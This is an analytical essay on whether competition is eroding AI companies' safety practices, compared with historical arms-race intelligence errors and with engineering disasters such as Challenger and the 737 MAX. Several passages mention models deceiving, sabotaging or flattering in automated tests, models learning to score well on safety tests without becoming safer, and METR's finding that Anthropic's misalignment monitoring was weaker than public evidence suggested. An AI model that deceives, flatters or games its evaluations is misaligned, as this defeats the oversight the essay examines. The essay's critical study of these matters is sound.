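In other respects, outside scrutiny has increased. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬,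 2026).

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a real check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's powers, and METR's staff are too close to the companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. Even so, a reviewer with close access and imperfect independence can find problems that a fully independent outsider would miss.

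### Staff who resigned or lost their jobs

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*.

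On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" over the handling of sensitive information and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed OpenAI's account and accused it of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, though he considered that communication part of his job.

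Five people are too few to show that safety staff are leaving faster than others. Robinson is a valuable witness because he saw the reports being written, but the word "broken" doesn't identify a test that OpenAI dropped or shortened. The dismissals may matter more for their effect on future evidence. The three researchers said they feared the company's messages about their firing had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, outsiders will hear less from OpenAI's staff.

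### What METR learned from Anthropic's unpublished evidence

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR had the internal version of Anthropic's report but no wider access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

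METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

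In this case, public evidence made a company's protection look better than it was. One case can't show whether this is typical, and Anthropic gives outsiders more to check than most developers do. The review also shows how protection can fall behind even if no one lowers a standard. If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, each more capable model needs better safeguards to keep the risk from rising. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in the August report.

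### The case that competition has improved safety

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has also given developers a strong incentive to build better safety tools. One such tool is Petri, an AI system that holds long, realistic conversations with a model and tries to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model scores the results. By this measure, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI misbehaved much less over the course of 2025, even as they became more capable. xAI's models did not show the same progress.

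Automated tests like this could also explain why some testing periods got shorter, since a developer that can run thousands of test conversations overnight may need fewer weeks of testing. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that societies mostly discover what is safe through trial and correction. On this view, a developer that releases and fixes models quickly can learn more about safety than one that waits.

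But the scores measure models' behavior in tests, and developers use them to guide training. Jan Leike of Anthropic welcomed Petri because it gave his team "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score to improve step by step. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or just taught them to do well on such tests. Rinehart concedes that progress may not continue as models become more capable.

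The scores also don't show that competition caused the improvement. Without close rivals, developers might have built the same tools more slowly or used them more thoroughly. But businesses don't want a model that lies to or flatters them, so the argument that competition helped fits the evidence from other industries, where it improved quality that customers could see.

### Anthropic's delay and what it cost

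On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up speed for safety.

The AI Futures Project, which models the path to very advanced AI, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

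These figures measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive, and a delay can have other benefits. If Anthropic's staff spend the six weeks improving security, that could be worth far more than dangerous AI arriving three days later. The estimate is more useful as a measure of what Anthropic gave up. Losing only a few days to rivals is a small sacrifice, and investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

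Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. This shows restraint under competition, but because the slowdown followed the incidents, it is weak evidence of how careful the companies are before something goes wrong.

Such examples can easily support opposite conclusions, as a public exchange between Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shows. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Calvin listed nine actions he thought conflicted with the company's talk of caution, including heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei answered by listing costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, such as strict biological filters and holding back Mythos, but admitted that the company could have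 handled some of Calvin's examples better. Because neither man worked from a list fixed in advance, each could choose the examples that suited his argument.

### Are safety standards falling?

Several companies have weakened their written promises, especially their promises to pause. The frameworks alone establish this. Zhu's count and the Future of Life Institute's comments support it, but they draw on many of the same documents, so they add less than independent evidence would. Some of these changes may be adaptation, because companies later found some thresholds in the early frameworks vague or impossible to apply.

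Whether practice has become worse overall is much less clear. Outside testers report having less time for testing, but at least one now has far more access to Anthropic. Models behave better in automated tests, although companies can easily train for those tests. xAI shows the clearest decline of any single company. Its score on the institute's index almost halved in a year, but that score covers promises and publications as well as conduct.

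A greater concern is that safeguards may not keep up with the danger. METR tested a model that was too strong for its hardest tasks, and attributed low risk at Anthropic mainly to the models' limits. Meanwhile, Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Unless safeguards improve at a similar pace, models could become more dangerous without any company breaking a rule or shortening a test.

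### Is competition the cause?

Insiders leave little doubt that AI companies feel pressure from their rivals. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for government help in controlling the speed of AI research, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Staff of the leading developers signed it in July 2026, and it now has 1,386 signatures. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make the risks of AI worse. These statements are good evidence of a race, but they don't identify a safeguard that anyone dropped because of it.

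The evidence that competition eroded a safety standard is strongest for Anthropic's promise to pause, because the company and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, both named rivals as a reason for dropping it. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* presents the change as part of a wider loosening, but also describes Anthropic being rewarded for refusing to follow rivals, when its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts after it rejected the Pentagon's terms.

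The weaker rules could also be a response to the law. If a developer breaks its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million, so even a company with no rivals has a reason to promise less. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's separate compliance framework, published just before the law took effect, attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels.

The dates in Zhu's study suggest that the law can't be the main explanation. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions before January 2026, when the law took effect, and 72% afterwards. They also far outnumbered strengthenings in both Anthropic's October 2024 revision and OpenAI's April 2025 revision, which came before California passed the law. Competition and the discovery that early promises were unworkable are therefore more likely causes. Anthropic gave both reasons for its 2026 rewrite, but outsiders can't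 tell how much each contributed.

The main evidence that competition has weakened safety practices comes from unnamed sources, who said that OpenAI shortened its tests to keep up with rivals. No published evidence links the gap in Anthropic's filters to a competitor, and METR's shortage of hard tasks has a technical explanation. The three companies with the best grades also build some of the most capable models. This could be because companies that are behind take more risks to catch up, but the top three also have more money to spend on safety. The companies already have testing records that could help distinguish between these explanations.

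## How well did observers detect earlier arms races?

Nobody can yet check judgements about AI companies against the full record, because the companies hold most of it. We can do so for older arms races, because governments have opened many of their files and historians have worked out what the rivals were doing. In three cases, British or American officials believed a rival was racing much harder than it was. In a fourth, American analysts suspected a secret Soviet programme but underestimated its size.

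### German battleships in 1909

In autumn 1908, the British Admiralty, which ran the navy, learned that Germany was promising shipyards contracts for new dreadnoughts, the most powerful warships of the time, about six months early. The Admiralty had assumed that Germany would have no more than 13 dreadnoughts by spring 1912. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes how the Admiralty came to expect 17 and to think 21 possible, while Britain would have 18. The public demanded more ships with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and Britain ordered eight, after ordering only two the year before. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in spring 1912.

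The early contracts were real. Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché in Berlin, confirmed a German newspaper's report of them and learned that shipyards were already collecting materials. Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms company Vickers, was turned away from a shipyard in Danzig, so he walked onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship about a month before the contract was due. In March 1909, Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy's building programme, admitted that he had promised two contracts early and said he had done it to get a better price.

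Germany started the ships early but did not finish them early. The head of British naval intelligence thought German shipyards could complete them in little more than two years, but they still needed 36 to 40 months.

The Admiralty had probably heard an innocent explanation before the scare began. Heath's predecessor, Philip Dumas, later wrote that he had told the Admiralty in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep their shipyard workers employed during a slump. The head of the navy made the same point in a letter ten days after meeting Dumas. Early contracts were consistent with both this explanation and the alarming one, so they could not show which was right. The time that German yards took to finish ships would have been a better test.

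Germany was building a large fleet, but the British alarm about a secret acceleration was false. The scare still made the naval race worse. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, British suspicion of secret German shipbuilding coexisted with German fear of a sudden British attack.

### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. By then, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and it had some of the world's best physicists. These were good reasons to fear a German bomb, but they revealed little about what Germany was doing.

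*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), by Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that in June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build an atomic bomb. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the project's physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The United States was just starting its own bomb effort, the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in 1944.

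Alsos, an American mission of scientists and soldiers, followed the Allied armies across Europe to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, it found German physicists' papers showing that Germany was nowhere near building one. The main reason for the Manhattan Project was gone, but the work continued, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945.

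### Soviet bombers and missiles

In July 1955, American officers watching an air display in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new long-range bomber. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* attributes the count to a trick, in which apparently the same ten aircraft flew past repeatedly in different formations. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that nobody has confirmed the trick. The official American forecast in 1956 was that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

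CIA economists found the mistake by reading the numbers on the aircraft's tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14 and 20 to 24, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built bombers in batches of five, not ten, and that production was about half of what the Air Force believed.

The dispute ended when a bigger fear, of Soviet missiles, replaced it. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Six weeks later it put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. Many Americans believed they were falling behind and called the difference the "missile gap".

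Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history that is now declassified, compared the forecast that American intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with what the Soviets had actually built:

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force's forecast | Agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
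| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The agencies' forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. For mid-1963, it was about four or five times too high.

Some of the signs had been accurate. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by August 1959, but there had been only 25. The panel correctly concluded that the Soviet effort was not a crash programme. No one had found an operational launch site either, but American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles might have been somewhere else. The flights stopped in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down one of the planes.

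Satellite photographs settled the question of whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The first successful mission of the Corona programme, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights, according to Bird and Bird. Clearer pictures in the summer of 1961 showed that many suspected launch sites were not launch sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had already told them that Khrushchev was bluffing.

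In June 1961, the agencies still thought the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. By September they had cut this to between 10 and 25. The September estimate, which the US State Department published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The Air Force disagreed and forecast about 250. The actual number was 91, which was within the September estimate's range.

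Belfield and Ruhl quote the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg as saying that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at "exactly four ICBMs". Later analysis produced the figure of four, so even the corrected estimate was too high. The United States had about 40 at the time, so the gap was real but in America's favour.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, just as it was beginning a huge expansion of its own programme. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American analysts had already suspected a military laboratory in the city of working on biological weapons.

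*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how US intelligence analysts changed their view of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In October 1979, CIA analysts had only rumours from émigrés and found too little evidence to blame a weapons laboratory. They then went back over satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring and found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the Soviet defence minister. The US State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* records that by March 1980 most of the agencies saw a "high probability" that the laboratory still had an active weapons programme. The department's own analysts accepted that the outbreak involved biological weapons but not that the laboratory was still producing them.

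Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, was more doubtful. The reports came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988, after Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible". He changed his mind once he could visit the city, in 1992 and 1993. Nearly all the victims his team identified had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and tissue from the dead showed they had inhaled the spores.

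By then, insiders had revealed much more. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that a military accident had caused the outbreak. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation that ran much of the programme, later described it. The programme had employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). A plant that the Soviets set up in Kazakhstan after the accident could have made an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Wampler and Blanton conclude that even the Reagan administration's accusations had understated the problem.

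### The errors compared

| Case | Signs at the time | What observers believed | What was true | Error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German battleships, 1909 | Early contracts, stockpiled materials, bigger factories | 17 dreadnoughts by spring 1912, possibly 21 | 10 | False alarm about the pace of a real race | A much larger British building programme and more mutual suspicion |
| German atomic bomb, 1939–44 | The discovery of fission, a halt to uranium sales, expert physicists | Germany might build a bomb first | Germany had decided against an all-out effort in 1942 | False alarm | The bomb arrived earlier, at great expense |
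| Soviet bombers and missiles, 1955–61 | An air display, missile tests, Sputnik, Khrushchev's boasts | 500 bombers, then 140–200 ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | About half the expected bomber production, and 4 launchers | False alarm | About a dozen American weapons programmes started or sped up |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1972–92 | An anthrax outbreak, roadblocks, émigrés' reports | A probable programme at Sverdlovsk, which some experts doubted | The largest such programme in history | Missed warning, at least about its scale | The Soviet Union violated a treaty for two decades, and the harm this did is hard to measure |

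These cases show that governments with money, expertise and strong reasons to be accurate can make very large errors in either direction. Three false alarms and one missed warning don't mean that false alarms are three times as common, though. The cases are well known partly because the mistakes were so large, and correct warnings usually attract less attention. Missed warnings are also harder to count, since a weapons programme that stayed secret can't appear in the table.

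These four cases can't show what would have happened if the estimates had been right. The United States might have built ICBMs almost as quickly without believing in a missile gap, and knowing more about Soviet biological weapons might not have stopped the Soviet program. In all four, governments were counting or looking for a rival's weapons, so they don't test whether an outsider can tell that a competitor is cutting its safety standards, which may be harder to detect than a missile.

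### Why the estimates were wrong

In two of the false alarms, analysts estimated what a rival could build and then overestimated the chance that it would. The British calculated that Germany had the shipyards and gun factories to start eight or nine battleships a year, more than Britain's maximum of six. They overlooked the armour plate, which came almost entirely from one group of companies and usually arrived late. Seligmann also blames the German navy's complicated purchasing system, which delayed ships through late inspections and hasty design changes. An observer who counts only an AI developer's chips could likewise overlook a shortage of something else.

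American analysts calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy the targets that American planners thought it wanted to hit. Air Force analysts combined this figure with the factory's floor space and an assumption that its staff worked two shifts, and arrived at an estimate of about 500. When the bombers failed to appear, they "essentially changed 'bombers' to 'ICBMs'" but kept the number, according to Kaplan's chapter in Bird and Bird. They kept their belief about Soviet aims even after discovering that the evidence for it was wrong.

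Observers also struggled to judge intent at Sverdlovsk, but there the difficulty encouraged doubt that the laboratory was making weapons. The treaty allowed countries to keep small amounts of anthrax for defensive research. Meselson estimated that the laboratory had released at most a gram, which could have come from permitted work. American weapons experts thought it must have released kilograms. People could therefore agree that the laboratory had leaked anthrax but disagree about why it had the anthrax.

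#### Budgets and rivalry between services

The three American armed services stood to gain or lose funding depending on how many missiles the Soviets had. The Air Force ran the main American bomber and missile programmes, and in August 1960 it forecast that the Soviets would have 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, forecast 200. The CIA preferred an estimate of 400. Self-interest probably explains much of the difference between these forecasts, but it can't explain the whole error, because even the lowest was more than twice the actual number.

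A source with a financial interest can still be right. H. H. Mulliner managed a British arms factory and stood to profit if the navy ordered more ships. In 1906 he told the Admiralty that Krupp, which made most of Germany's heavy guns, was greatly expanding. An officer asked for "an unprejudiced source" to confirm the claim, and the naval attaché's visits did so. The Admiralty's mistake came later, when it assumed that bigger factories and early contracts meant Germany would finish its ships sooner.

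Some historians have suspected that the Admiralty invented or exaggerated the scare to get a larger budget. Seligmann finds this unconvincing. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, had been appointed largely because he favoured lower spending, and he risked his career by demanding eight ships. In 1913, when the Admiralty had nothing left to gain from the scare, its internal documents still described the early contracts as fact.

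#### Concealment

The Soviet Union hid its weakness in missiles and its strength in biological weapons, so analysts could infer little from secrecy alone about whether they were overestimating or underestimating a program. Khrushchev's bluff about missiles worked because outsiders couldn't check it. In June 1959, CIA analysts accepted as fact that the Soviet Union had begun mass-producing ICBMs, although they had seen little new evidence of it. An AI company might likewise exaggerate its progress to impress investors while saying little about the safety tests it has dropped.

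Pretending to have a weapons programme can help start a real arms race. In the late 1960s, the United States tried to convince the Soviets that it had a secret biological weapons programme. A later history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas calls this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The deception may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never given up such weapons, and so encouraged the Soviet programme. But Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish why the Soviet Union built its programme, so the deception's effect is unknown.

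#### What nobody could see directly

Each of these errors lasted until someone got a direct look or an insider talked. But these methods work better on some kinds of programme than others. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile launcher, which is large and has few other uses, but they can't show whether a laboratory's staff are making a vaccine or a weapon. Understanding the Soviet biological programme took defectors, a new government and visits to the site.

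Like weapons research in a laboratory, AI development is harder to observe from outside than missile launchers are. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether its chips are training a dangerous model, testing one for safety or answering customers' questions. Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal systems, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, therefore come closer than any count of data centres to doing what the Corona satellites did for counting missiles.

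Good access can also correct errors in either direction. The satellite photographs of 1961, famous for exposing a false alarm, also showed a large force of shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. The agencies kept their estimate of about 250 to 300 launchers for these missiles and became more confident in it.

### The case against hasty claims of a race

Belfield and Ruhl use the German bomb and the missile gap to argue that governments should be slower to believe they are in a race. In both cases, talented people thought an enemy was about to gain a decisive weapon. They pushed for an all-out effort, discovered that the enemy was making no such effort, and in some cases came to regret it deeply. The weapons they helped develop sooner also endangered everyone. Belfield and Ruhl add that the Soviet Union could not have built an atomic bomb so quickly without stealing secrets from the American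 project.

They think AI is especially prone to this kind of mistake because software is harder to inspect than traditional weapons. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fake an advance in AI fairly easily and lead its rivals to spend heavily trying to match it. They recommend gathering more intelligence and assessing it calmly. They don't claim that every race is imaginary, and they think the scientists of 1942 were right to push for a bomb, given how little those scientists knew.

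Their main AI example has not held up well. In 2022, they thought warnings of an "AI gap" with China were overblown because the United States and its allies led in chips, research and talent. Four years later, the two House committee chairmen who investigated American companies' use of Chinese models found that those models performed nearly as well as the best American ones. This shows how quickly a reassuring estimate can go out of date, though it doesn't prove that the earlier warnings were well founded.

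The strongest argument for racing on uncertain evidence is that missing a real race can do far more harm than racing against nobody. If Germany had been close to a bomb and the Allies had done nothing, Hitler might have been the only leader with nuclear weapons. If missing a real race were nine times as harmful as racing against nobody, a government would do better to race whenever it thought the chance of a real rival was above 10%. That policy could be right even if most of the government's efforts turned out to be unnecessary.

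But this calculation assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm. A false alarm does more harm if the needless effort frightens the rival into starting a real one. If it does three times as much harm as first assumed, the government should wait until the chance of a real race is above 25%. Analysts disagree about how often this happens. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites work from the 1970s in which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged the view that the United States was the main cause of its arms race with the Soviet Union. War on the Rocks describes other Cold War studies prompted by worries that policymakers relied too much on the idea that each side simply reacts to the other.

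Wohlstetter also showed that a few famous cases can be misleading. He compared a decade of American forecasts made after the missile gap with what the Soviets later built, and found that most of the forecasts were too low. Analysts may have overcorrected after learning in 1961 that they had overestimated Soviet missiles. Winston Churchill, who as a minister opposed the extra battleships during the British naval scare, later wrote that he had been right about the German numbers but wrong about the danger, since Britain was at war with Germany five years after the scare.

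A government also has options between racing and doing nothing. The Corona programme cost far less than a missile force and did more to settle how many missiles the United States needed. When a false alarm and a missed warning would both do great harm, it makes sense to pay for better information first, provided it will arrive before the decision is due. Such information can arrive late, though. American officials waited four years after the first Soviet ICBM test for photographs good enough to correct their estimate, and the Manhattan Project was less than a year from testing a bomb by the time Alsos reached Strasbourg.

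## Did warning signs of slipping standards work in earlier industries?

Officials in those arms races were trying to work out how many weapons a rival had. People watching AI companies also need to notice when an organisation is becoming less careful. Investigators have reconstructed how this happened with the Space Shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX, American mortgages and Uber's self-driving cars. In all four cases, signs appeared before the harm, some of them years before, but the people who could have prevented it carried on.

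### The Space Shuttle's seals

Two solid rocket boosters, each built in segments, helped lift the Space Shuttle off the ground. A pair of rubber O-rings in each joint between segments kept hot gas from escaping. On 28 January 1986, a joint on Challenger's right booster leaked and the Shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the warnings back to 1977, more than eight years before the accident. A test that year showed that pressure made a joint in the booster rockets open slightly, although its designers had expected it to close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center wrote in January 1978 that a proper seal was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, didn't think the test proved there was a serious problem, and NASA kept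 the design.

Nobody had expected hot gas to reach the Shuttle's O-rings, but on the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. NASA ignored the damage in its review before the next flight. A year later, it formally recognised that the failure of a single ring could destroy the Shuttle, because the second ring might not work as a backup, but managers signed a waiver to keep flying.

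When the damage recurred in February 1984, engineers calculated that gas could burn at most 0.090 inches into a ring. A test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in a nozzle joint. That ring never sealed, and only the second ring prevented a leak.

In July 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded with a "launch constraint", a formal hold on flights until someone had solved the problem or could justify flying with it. He then waived the constraint for six launches in a row. Challenger flew without a recorded waiver because five days earlier NASA's tracking system had wrongly listed the problem as closed. A Thiokol engineer had asked for the closure while his team was still looking for a solution, and he told the commission he did so "because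 I was asked to do it."

Cold weather made the rings stiffer and slower to seal, and Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees Fahrenheit. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of the seven earlier flights with damage to the joints between segments. Those temperatures, 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees, show little pattern without the undamaged flights for comparison. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

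NASA was also trying to launch much more often. In 1985 it projected 24 flights a year by 1990, although the Presidential Commission found that the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* later acknowledged that complacency and schedule pressure "led to an erosion in flight safety". Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the Shuttle for commercial satellites, but this evidence concerns schedule pressure, which can affect safety with or without a close rival.

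### How a danger becomes normal

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the accident, calls this process the normalisation of deviance. An organisation sees something that shouldn't happen under its design, investigates, and decides that the problem is acceptable. The next problem then looks normal if it is no worse than the last one. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises the idea as the gradual redefinition of the abnormal as normal.

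Vaughan argued in a 1996 book that NASA's managers mostly followed the rules and believed the Shuttle was safe to fly. If she is right, an observer who looks only for broken rules or dishonest managers will miss this kind of erosion. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was harsher, calling the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". Some people at Thiokol never accepted the damage as normal. One manager, Robert Ebeling, began a report in October 1985 with the word "HELP!" He thought the company should stop shipping boosters, but later testified that he had not told the right people.

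NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing, and the Shuttle broke apart on its way home. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that foam may have come off on every mission. Foam had come off the same spot as on Columbia's last launch on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, including one less than four months before the accident. In a separate chapter, the Board concluded that NASA had tolerated the problem "without sufficient engineering justification".

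The board's account closely matches Vaughan's theory, but Vaughan largely wrote *History As Cause* herself, so the match doesn't independently confirm the theory. The board also blamed years of tight budgets and schedule pressure, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 why organisations keep drifting in this direction. He pictured their work within three boundaries. If the work becomes too expensive, the organisation goes bankrupt. If it demands too much effort, the staff can't keep up. If it becomes too careless, there is an accident. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, and both push the work towards the accident boundary. Competition makes the push from managers stronger.

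People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident. Backup systems make the danger harder to see, because one safeguard can fail without any visible effect as long as another works. This happened on the Shuttle in April 1985, when the second O-ring held after the first failed. Rasmussen thought that making the boundary of safe operation visible would help more than repeatedly telling people to be careful.

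An AI developer would be drifting in this way if it released a model despite a failed safety test, reasoning that the previous model had failed the same test and nothing had gone wrong.

### Boeing's response to a rival

Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling aircraft, in December 2010. Boeing responded nine months later with the 737 MAX. A House committee that investigated the MAX found that Boeing had been under significant pressure to compete with the A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

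The 737 MAX's new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of about $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. This gave Boeing a commercial reason to play down anything new that pilots might need to practise, including MCAS.

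The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, found that Boeing engineers had spotted key parts of the danger in June 2016, when they asked what would happen if the sensor gave false readings and whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Their colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or dealt with them inadequately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017.

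On 28 October 2018, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, worked out how to stop it. After landing, the captain reported several warnings but did not mention the switches the crew had used to stop MCAS. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft, faced the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

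The FAA then had a few months to prevent the second crash. In December 2018, it estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019 and had not finished when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March, killing 157 people.

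Boeing also had a more general sign of trouble. In November 2016, about two years before the first crash, the company surveyed employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf about undue pressure. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced it, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, later stressed that 97% of the employees surveyed knew how to report such pressure, but that doesn't explain why so many had experienced it.

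The figure is hard to interpret, though, without knowing how many such employees felt undue pressure on aircraft that never crashed.

Edward Pierson's warning shows how easily hindsight can make a warning look like a successful prediction. In June 2018, Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff were skipping established procedures, and he recommended pausing production. Boeing kept speeding production up, and the first crash came less than five months later. The committee found no evidence that the problems Pierson identified had contributed to either crash. He may well have been right that standards were falling in the factory, but the fault that brought down both aircraft was in the design, which he had nothing to do with.

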